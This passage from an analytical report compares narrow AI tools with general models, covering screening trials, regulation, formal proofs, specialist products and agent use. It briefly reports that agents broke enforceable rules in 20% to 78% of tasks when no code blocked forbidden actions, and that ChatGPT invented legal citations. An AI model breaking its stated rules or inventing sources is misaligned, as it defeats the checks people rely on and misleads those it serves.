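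Screening found 76 more cancers in the trial's AI group than in the comparison group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), according to the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused illness after the two years of follow-up, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

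A trial of doctors using software also doesn't measure how well they work without it. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors had routinely used AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When they worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a single study and other changes may explain the fall, but the result matters to a hospital that depends on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

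England is now recruiting for a larger trial, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million for nearly 700,000 women over three years, or about £14 a woman. A health service can afford this for a standard product, but custom-built software is harder and more expensive to validate. A hospital with its own software and 7,000 women to screen would expect only about 12 interval cancers in two years, too few to show whether the software had helped.

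### What regulators ask for

The FDA clears most medical AI through its 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that reads images, the evidence is usually its accuracy on stored images not used in training, and sometimes an experiment in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. The agency doesn't usually require a trial like MASAI. A maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, including how it will retrain and test the model.

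Software that works without a specialist has had to pass a harder test. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that detects eye damage in people with diabetes. In 900 patients, the system caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Both figures met targets set before the trial began. Epic's first sepsis model, by contrast, reached hospitals without FDA clearance.

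American banks have faced broader expectations since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Under the guidance, banks should check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The people doing these checks should be independent of the developers and have enough authority to get faults fixed. The guidance also covered models bought from suppliers, even when the supplier kept the details secret.

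The last of the three checks compares the defaults a model predicted with the defaults that occurred. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. As long as borrowers default independently, the number should fall between about 170 and 230 in 95% of years. If 300 borrowers default, something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed, but the bank learns this only after it has lent the money. Borrowers also don't default independently in a recession, so a model can pass the check for ten good years and then fail it when a recession comes.

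Banks have a strong reason to do these checks well because they bear much of the loss from a bad loan. A hospital that buys a poor sepsis model may never find out, since nobody counts the cases a better model would have detected.

### Safety that comes from building the system

Regulators mostly look at a finished product. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that much of the safety of narrow AI comes earlier, from the work of building it. Their example is policing. To build a model that predicts reoffending, a team has to define reoffending, collect labelled cases and measure the model's errors. It can then compare those errors by age or ethnicity. With a general-purpose model, a police force can write a prompt and start using the answers the same day, so checking becomes optional.

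Relins and Birks add that narrow systems are slow and expensive to build, which keeps their number low enough for auditors to keep up. Human review also works better with a narrow system. An officer can weigh a risk score against facts the model didn't have. But if the software summarises a long case file, the officer can find an omission only by reading the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Relins and Birks therefore recommend using a narrow tool wherever one is practical. They also recommend that police pause operational use of general models until researchers have worked out how to test them in that setting.

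Relins and Birks's argument explains why owners of narrow systems are more likely to have measured something, but not why they would have measured the right thing. Epic defined the outcome its model would predict, collected hundreds of thousands of cases and measured the model's errors, but doctors still rejected its definition of the outcome. Relins and Birks also think that findings from one deployment of a narrow system carry over to others, but the spread of results for Epic's model suggests this is too optimistic. A general model's performance is hard to measure in open-ended uses, but a police force can test one on a bounded task, for example by having it sort 1,000 old reports that officers have already classified.

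Relins and Birks would treat any system built on a general model as general, however narrow its packaging. The experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that packaging can still constrain such a system considerably. Their agents ran on general models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but had access only to the functions needed for one job, such as managing airline bookings. Before an agent cancels a ticket, ordinary code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. Such code could enforce 93 (74%) of 126 requirements for agents in three fields, and all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks.

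Without the code that blocked every forbidden action, agents broke at least one of the enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, even though their instructions contained the rules. With the code, they broke none and finished at least as many tasks. In a test of an in-car assistant, the success rate rose from 59% to 72%, perhaps because a blocked action came with an error message that helped the agent try something else. For airline bookings with GPT-5, the success rate rose only from 68% to 70%.

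These guarantees cover the agent's actions, but not whether what it tells people is true. The airline's code can stop a forbidden refund, but it can't stop the agent from giving a passenger the wrong advice about a visa. So a supplier can make a general model much easier to check where the main danger is a forbidden transaction. Relins and Birks's objection still holds in policing, where a misleading summary can cause the harm.

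### Proofs about a neural network

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a trained model itself. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers had computed the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. For an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than three megabytes.

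Each network contains 300 units that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Knowing which units are passing their numbers on reduces the network to a set of linear equations. But 300 units with two states each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a solver that splits the problem into separate cases only when it has to. The solver could prove, for instance, that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, for any combination of distance, speed and angle in the stated range.

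The solver also found violations of some other desired properties. But each proof, though correct, covered only a single piece of advice, so it didn't show that two aircraft would avoid each other over a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated what happens when an aircraft keeps following the advice. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight, they found cases that ended in a collision.

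### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such methods to much more powerful systems. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Such a limit would supply the kind of guarantee that Aguirre demands in *Keep the Future Human*.

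Few commercial systems were built this way, but their failures can be sorted by which part was missing or wrong.

| System | Evidence in its favour | What that evidence left out | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of ORION | Good results in laboratory tests | Where parcels were in the van, and when businesses wanted collections | Specification |
| Southwest's crew software | Worked as designed in normal conditions | Thousands of changes that staff had not yet recorded | World model |
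| Epic's first sepsis model | Epic's own validation | The definition of sepsis that doctors use | Specification |
| Early mammogram software | Studies on test images | Whether radiologists found more cancers in ordinary use | Specification |
| ACAS Xu prototype | Proofs about single pieces of advice | The whole encounter between two aircraft | Specification |

The specification was the hardest part in these five cases. Sorting the failures took some judgement, since Epic's model also suffered from differences between hospitals, which is a fault in the world model. The cases are also well-known failures, not a random sample. But they come from very different fields, and none of them failed because of a mistake in the verifier's mathematics.

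The verifier may still be hard to build for advanced AI. Companies rarely tried to prove anything about a large trained model and accepted error rates instead, and the ACAS Xu networks are tiny compared with a modern language model. The world model will also be harder to build for a system that can affect many parts of society than for one that can only turn an aircraft. But for the bounded products in the commercial record, better proofs would have prevented few of these failures, and more time with drivers, doctors and schedulers would probably have prevented more.

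### Cheaper proofs

Proofs are now getting much easier to produce. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version of only 76,000 lines followed within days, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

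No person could have checked 17 million lines by reading them, but it was enough to trust the small program that checks the steps and to confirm that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Confirming the statement was easy because it is short and mathematicians had agreed on it for more than a century. Hospitals have no agreed statement of what a safe sepsis model is, and Epic and its critics couldn't even agree on which patients had sepsis.

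Cheaper proofs reduce only part of the cost of a guarantee, because someone must still specify what the system has to do. Suppose a proof for a hospital system costs $1 million and the specification costs another $500,000. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to $10,000, the total falls from $1.5 million to $510,000, and even a free proof would save only another $10,000. Products with short, settled specifications gain the most, and these are usually narrow.

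AI can also help write specifications. Hong and colleagues used a language model to carry out a hazard analysis for an assistant that handles medical records, and it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a random sample of 4%, had a model merge similar ones, and found that the assistant lacked the functions to meet some requirements in the resulting policy. A language model can produce such a list quickly, and the list may include dangers that the designers had overlooked. But doctors and managers would still have to decide which requirements they wanted and what to do when two conflict.

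## Do general models beat specialised ones at the specialists' own tasks?

XCON, ORION and the early fraud filters competed with clerks, paper and other narrow software. Since about 2022, buyers have also been able to use a general-purpose model for many such jobs. General models have overtaken specialised ones in several kinds of text work, including some where a company had paid for its own model. The evidence on medical images is mixed, and specialised systems still lead in fields such as weather forecasting and card fraud detection.

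### Why breadth might help, and why it might not

A general model's simplest advantage is that its developer can spread the cost of training over many uses. If a developer spends $1 billion on a model that people use for 10,000 kinds of task, it needs to recover an average of only $100,000 from each. A specialist supplier has to recover its whole training cost from one trade. Training on other subjects can also improve a model's work on a narrow one. A contract about a drug patent involves chemistry and accounting as well as law, and training only on contracts would cover little of either.

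*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues more broadly, from 70 years of AI research, that as computing gets cheaper, programs that rely on search and learning overtake within a few years the ones that experts have filled with knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Sutton's examples include the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go about 20 years later, speech recognition and computer vision.

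This argument is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow product. The 1997 machine relied on massive search but could only play chess. AlphaZero, a later Google DeepMind program, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained copy played a single game. A supplier can therefore follow Sutton's advice and still sell narrow tools. Suppliers whose advantage consists of hand-written rules or strategies are most at risk if Sutton is right.

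General models also have disadvantages. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (adjustable weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 7 billion parameters does about 70 times as much computation as one with 100 million, and is usually slower. A model trained mostly on text may also handle radar grids, protein coordinates or payment records badly. Engineers can also test a single job far more thoroughly than an open-ended one, as the record on checking showed.

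### Two early defeats for specialised language models

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch. About half the training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives. The model beat others of similar size on financial tests, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general model, two weeks earlier.

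Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan later compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT. On questions that required arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial posts and headlines were positive. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies in financial agreements, scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57, but a much simpler program trained for that one task scored about 83.

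GPT-4 was probably far more expensive to train, so the comparison doesn't show that it did better because it was general. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes the same point about medical models. Most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in age, size and training. The reason may not matter to a buyer, however. A supplier that sells to only one trade will often have a smaller training budget, so the buyer gets a weaker model.

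A similar result came from medicine later in 2023. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned on medical material, had scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without medical tuning, using a method called Medprompt. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises Medprompt's three steps. The software finds solved questions similar to the new one and shows them to the model, along with reasoning the model has written. It then asks the new question several times with the answer options in different orders, and takes the most common answer.

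Medprompt still required some specialised work, because it used solved medical questions. That work went into the instructions, which anyone can change in an afternoon, rather than into expensive training.

### Contest programming and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a clearer comparison, which OpenAI ran on its own models. OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. It then built o1-ioi to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, by giving o1 extra training on programming problems and adding a hand-designed strategy.

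The strategy split each contest problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had.

OpenAI later tried an early version of o3, a more capable general model, on the same problems. The model generated about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had used the most computation to generate.

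| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi without the hand-built strategy | 1807 | 156, choosing submissions at random |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396; a gold medal needed about 360 |

The specialised model, o1-ioi, was rated 541 points above o1, and the next general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher. During training, o3 had also learned part of the hand-made strategy for itself. On hard problems it often wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1-ioi competed live and OpenAI tested o3 afterwards. But the result fits Sutton's argument well, and a company that had built its business on the hand-made strategy would have had only a few months to profit from it.

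Specialisation still helps for a while with each new generation of models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system for the 2026 contest that again combines selected problems, extra training and repeated correction of answers. Its developers used the 2025 contest to choose the best adaptations.

The same thing happened in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard within the contest's time limit, working from the problems in ordinary language. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge found his 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, another general-purpose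 model. However, mathematicians relied on a narrow program, Lean's proof checker, to confirm the proof.

### Harvey drops its legal model and builds another

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is an example of how a specialised model can lose favour and later regain it. According to OpenAI, Harvey first tried adjusting general models and giving them relevant documents to read. This worked for simple questions but not for case-law research, where a lawyer needs support for a particular argument, so OpenAI and Harvey built a custom-trained model with more legal knowledge.

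General models soon caught up. In May 2025 Harvey (2025) announced that seven models, including three from OpenAI's competitors, beat its original system on Harvey's own legal test once it had fitted them into its product. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models scored about 60% on that test in 2024 and 90% in the generation that included GPT-5. According to *Workflow Ownership Replaces Model Moat*, a page from the company-research firm Sacra, Harvey dropped its custom model because general ones had beaten it. Harvey then competed on its connections to legal databases, document handling and help with installation.

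In August 2026 Harvey announced its own model, Harvey Tenet. Chen (2026) reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that Harvey made it by further training Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. Harvey claims that Tenet beats Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, according to *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Harvey has an interest in that result, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

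Harvey also had commercial reasons to want its own model. *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), from the technology site 新智元, reports that Harvey was processing 13 trillion tokens a month and buying all of them from suppliers that had started selling directly to lawyers. OpenAI had hired the founder of a contract-management company to lead its legal business, and Anthropic had released a document-review product. But Harvey kept buying from them. In September, OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how Harvey uses that general model to draft documents.

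Harvey Tenet is trained and used for specialised work, but most of its ability comes from a general model. Harvey made it using only about 150 graphics processors for two months. Fields like law may therefore keep their specialised products even if very few companies train a specialised model from scratch.

### Medicine in 2026

Two studies published within weeks of each other reached different conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from general models or from tools built for them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, in which researchers at the New York hospital group NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on both 500 standard test questions, graded by a panel of AI models, and 100 real questions from doctors, graded by 12 doctors.

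OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the lead researcher denied, and objected that general models had probably seen the standard questions during training. That objection doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, which two outside experts considered the most convincing part of the study.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 American doctors compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly broke even, while GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21 points. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

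OpenEvidence sent out the survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers were independent of the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the survey. The general models had web search but little medical prompting, so the prompting methods that followed Medprompt might have narrowed the gap.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users, while the NYU study took its questions from users of a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each kind of product did better on the questions its own users had asked. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell from 25 points to 14 on a separate set of test questions. One doctor told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Both studies' results may hold for the questions they used, but neither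 study measured whether patients did better.

The effect of breadth is easier to isolate with Google's MedGemma. Google made it by training Gemma 3, a fairly small general model, on medical text and images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares MedGemma with the original Gemma 3 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model.

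| Test | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 86 | 75 | 94 |
| Skin conditions in photographs | 72 | 67 | 81 |
| Tissue samples under a microscope | 72 | 42 | 43 |
| Eye disease in photographs of the retina | 75 | 20 | 28 |
| Chest X-rays from a source not used in training | 50 | 26 | 37 |

Medical training helped on every test, but a bigger general model still did better on exam questions and skin images. One likely reason is that general training data contain plenty of medical text and skin photographs but few labelled images of tissue slides or retinas. MedGemma had trained on images from the same sources as the tissue and eye tests, so the chest X-rays are the fairest of the image tests. Google chose these comparisons for its own model, which it released in July 2025, and newer general models may have closed some of the gaps.

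General models don't always win on text tasks either. Medical records staff have to match a phrase such as "heart attack" to the right entry in an official vocabulary. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models often invented entries and were less accurate on average than models built for the task. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a classifier with 100 million parameters sorted patients' requests better than two larger models, a general one with 7 billion parameters and a medical one. Only the classifier had trained on the hospital's own data, which taught it the hospital's categories. Its advantage came from that custom training rather than from medical knowledge.

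### Weather, proteins, chess and card fraud

Most of the strongest specialised systems work with data other than text. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. AIFS takes a grid of temperatures, winds and pressures, predicts the grid six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. The centre said AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The American weather service put similar models into operation that December.

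Forecasting is therefore a competition between two kinds of narrow system, which still depend on each other. Physics-based software produced the records of past weather that AIFS learned from and helps supply the starting point for each forecast. When someone asks a chatbot about tomorrow's rain, it normally looks up a forecast from one of these systems.

In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The 2024 version also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its makers reported that it was at least 50% better than earlier methods at predicting how proteins bind to other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold thus gained from covering more of biology, without needing general abilities such as writing essays or computer programs.

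Chess programs are even narrower. Stockfish is free, runs on an ordinary laptop and is far stronger than any human player. When Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general models in August 2025, o3 won, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. General models have improved a lot since then, but a model that can run programs has little reason to choose its own moves when it could run Stockfish.

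Specialised fraud filters hold their place because they are faster and cheaper than general models. A payment network has to decide on a card payment in a fraction of a second. In October 2026 the three leading models in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which tests legal reasoning, took between 9 and 13 seconds a question. Smaller general models are faster, but they still have to read a payment as text. The payments company Stripe has instead trained one model on tens of billions of transactions and uses it to detect several kinds of fraud. Stripe said in 2025 that the model raised its detection of one type of attack on large merchants from 59% to 97%. Like AlphaFold, Stripe's model is broader than its predecessors but confined to one field.

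In all four fields, a general agent can use the specialised model as a tool. Wider use of general agents could therefore increase sales of specialised models, although the agent's supplier might keep most of the profit.

### A generalist in a simulated market

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generalist would drive out specialists in an artificial market. AI agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, and the agent that successfully completes the task collects a reward. Suppose a search agent bids $2 and finds a useful document, then a second agent bids $5 and earns a $10 reward for the answer. The search agent makes a $3 profit and the second agent makes $5. The system removes agents that run out of money and makes altered copies of rich ones.

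For questions about company accounts, Qi and colleagues gave each specialist one tool, such as a search of official filings, then added a generalist with all four tools. The generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th of 30 training tasks, then fell back to a single agent. Specialists in filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists' instructions became more specific about a few recurring mistakes, while the generalist accumulated broad advice to be careful about everything.

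This is weak evidence about real markets. Every agent ran on the same general-purpose model and differed only in its instructions and tools, so no specialised model took part. Creating a specialist required only new instructions, not the data collection and installation that make real specialised systems expensive. The agents could improve only by changing their instructions, which probably favoured agents with a narrower range of tasks.

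The results also depended heavily on the market's rules. When Qi and colleagues stopped replacing failed agents with corrected versions, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 26%, below the 45% scored by a single agent with every tool. The test had only 20 questions, so each was worth five percentage points. The experiment gives some support to Drexler's idea of dividing work into bounded roles, but a company could fill all those roles with one general model.

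### When a cheap specialist repays its cost

A specialised model costs money to build and saves money on each query. Let F be the cost of building it, T the number of years it lasts, M its yearly upkeep, g the cost of a query to a general model and s the cost of a query to the specialist. If both are equally accurate, the specialist breaks even at n queries a year, where:

n = (F/T + M) / (g − s)

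Suppose an insurer wants to sort incoming letters, and each query has 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. Vals AI lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a query costs 0.8 cents for input and 0.4 cents for output, or 1.2 cents in total. Assume that a small specialised model does the same job for 0.05 cents per query and lasts three years.

| Case | Build cost | Yearly upkeep | General model per query | Break-even queries per year |
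|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300,000 | $100,000 | 1.2 cents | 17 million |
| General model becomes ten times cheaper | $300,000 | $100,000 | 0.12 cents | 286 million |
| Specialist becomes ten times cheaper to build and maintain | $30,000 | $10,000 | 1.2 cents | 1.7 million |
| Both | $30,000 | $10,000 | 0.12 cents | 29 million |

Only a large insurer could have 17 million letters a year. Price cuts by suppliers of general models can also make a sensible investment unprofitable before it has paid for itself, which is a serious risk for a specialist that needs three years to recover its costs.

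Accuracy can easily matter more than these savings. If a mistake costs $5, the specialist's saving of 1.15 cents a query pays for only one extra mistake in about 435 queries. The insurer can reduce this problem by using both models. If the specialist handles the 90% of letters on which its confidence is high and the general model handles the rest, the average cost is 0.17 cents a letter, a seventh of the general model's price. Edwards (2025), in *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, describes a start-up that sells software for choosing between models in this way. A specialised product can also cost more per query than a general model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which medical systems built around general models were modestly more accurate than the models alone but used over ten times as many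 tokens.

Few companies have as much work of one kind as Harvey, and that volume makes the decision much easier. Its 150 processors ran for a total of about 216,000 hours over two months, which would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed $6 an hour. On 13 trillion tokens a month, saving 10 cents per million tokens would also come to $1.3 million, so Harvey would recover the computing cost in a month. If it could move only a tenth of its work to Tenet, that would take ten months. Staff, legal data and failed experiments would add to the cost.

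### Narrow tools built by general models

General models also make their specialised competitors cheaper to build. The insurer needs labelled examples to train the letter-sorting program. Paying people 50 cents a letter to label 100,000 letters would cost $50,000. A general model would label them for $1,200 at the price above, and could also write most of the software. The insurer could then use the small program every day and return to the general model only when the categories changed.

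This could revive custom tools that were too expensive before. In the earlier example of a machine-learning supplier, cutting the cost of custom work from $200,000 to $50,000 a customer raised the highest possible margin from 60% to 90%. But customers can use the same general models to build their own tools, so suppliers may have to pass on much of the saving. Companies that own unusual data or accept responsibility for the result would have more protection.

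A finished tool can run without the model that built it, but its owner may still need that model for repairs and updates. Harvey can keep its copy of Kimi K3, but it can't make Moonshot AI release the next version. Owners who rely on a model they can't download face more risk, since the supplier can raise the price, withdraw the model or forbid customers to train competing models on its output. The tool also learns the general model's mistakes. If the general model misfiles every letter about flood damage, the tool will too, and a test that treats the general model's labels as correct won't reveal the error.

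The effect of a tool-AI proposal therefore depends on whether it restricts only the systems people use or also the ones developers build with. Drexler's model already includes powerful services that design and test narrower ones. Aguirre would permit general models that only advise, and these could still help write and label training data. A total ban on general models would remove the cheapest way to make narrow tools and bring suppliers' costs closer to what they were before 2022. If developers keep using general models for this work, a hidden fault in one model could spread to thousands of narrow products, so testers would need examples and checks that didn't come from the same model.

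## Whether buyers and rules can sustain demand for tools that do not act alone

General models have made narrow tools cheaper to build, but the same models power agents. Tool suppliers therefore need customers who prefer advice to finished work, or rules that make human approval worthwhile. Recent data on what people connect to their AI systems show strong demand for software that acts.

### What people connect to their agents

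In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied the functions that agents can call, such as one that reads a calendar, sends an email or moves money. Developers call these functions tools, but the term is unrelated to tool AI. Stein collected 177,436 of these agent tools from public websites, all built to the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting AI models to other software. The number of tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

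A language model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose ones, which can operate a web browser or a whole computer. Human experts agreed with 81% of the labels for action and 72% of those for generality. Stein estimated use from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of the tools.

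| Kind of agent tool | Share of tools published | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose, of any kind | 14% | 45% |

Developers mostly publish narrow tools that read data, but most downloads are of tools that act. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, while general-purpose tools rose only from 41% to 50%. The two categories overlap heavily, since 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that could act.

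Downloads for reading and analysis also grew quickly. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Even if every download in January 2025 had been for reading or analysis, those uses would still have grown roughly sixtyfold. In a market growing this fast, a supplier of advice can do very well even as its share falls.

Downloads are a rough measure of use because they count installations, many of them by developers trying something out. Software work also accounted for 90% of the downloads. An action tool doesn't have to act alone, since the user can require approval for each click. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Errors build up over many steps, so organisations have reason to set a short limit even if they aren't worried about catastrophe.

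### What general-model revenue shows

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is more than six times what FICO earns in a year. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

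The revenue is good evidence of demand, but Anthropic may not be able to keep its profits as competitors cut their prices. Its own price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. It has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the latest rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Four quarters like the latest would bring in $68 billion, so the plan depends on further growth.

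Anthropic's total also doesn't show how much customers paid for autonomy. It combines payments from people who ask a chatbot questions, companies that run agents, and suppliers such as Harvey, which resell a general model inside a specialised product.

Some investors are sure that buyers will choose autonomous products. In *AI productivity tools are overhyped and overfunded. Investors should look elsewhere*, Malhi (2026) argues that a tool needing supervision can't compete with a product that does months of work in a weekend. Malhi is a partner at Northzone, a venture capital firm that has led large investments in autonomous systems, so he has a stake in this prediction. His main evidence is programming, where products moved from suggesting code to doing long projects alone, and he expects most other trades to follow. But programmers can run tests that catch many mistakes with little effort,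 while a lawyer who wants to check an argument may have to repeat much of the work.

### Narrow systems that act because waiting costs too much

Card-fraud filters came to act on their own while remaining narrow tools. Suppose a bank handles 10 million card payments a day and a person needs two minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 42,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the riskiest 1% would take only about 420, but those customers would still have to wait at the till. Blocking a suspicious payment at once and letting the customer confirm it by phone is much cheaper. Reversing a wrong block costs little, so people can review the filter's decisions afterwards.

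A trading firm often can't reverse a mistake, but it automates anyway because prices move too fast for people. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new trading software incorrectly and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for weak safeguards under a rule that already required brokers to limit risky orders automatically. Firms and the regulator continued to rely on other software to enforce the limits instead of going back to having a person approve every order. The trading programs still acted on their own, but their orders were checked against those limits.

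### Courts, licences and insurers

Liability gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but it also applies to advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The chatbot had taken no action on his booking. A company can't avoid liability simply by selling a tool that only gives advice, although mistakes in advice often cost less because the customer can notice them.

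Professional licensing protects human approval more directly. In many countries, only licensed people may prescribe certain medicines or represent a client in court. Stein found agent tools that process medical images but none that authorise prescriptions, as one would expect where the law requires a doctor's signature. But requiring a signature doesn't ensure that the signer reads carefully. Two licensed lawyers who used ChatGPT as a tool had a duty to check their brief, but they filed it with cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in 2023 a New York judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

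Violations of licensing rules are easiest to detect where another institution has to accept the result. A patient can ask a foreign chatbot for a diagnosis without anyone knowing, but a pharmacy will still require a valid prescription. A clinic could save most of a doctor's time by letting software make the decision and having the doctor sign without reading. To detect this, an inspector would have to check how long the doctor spent on each case.

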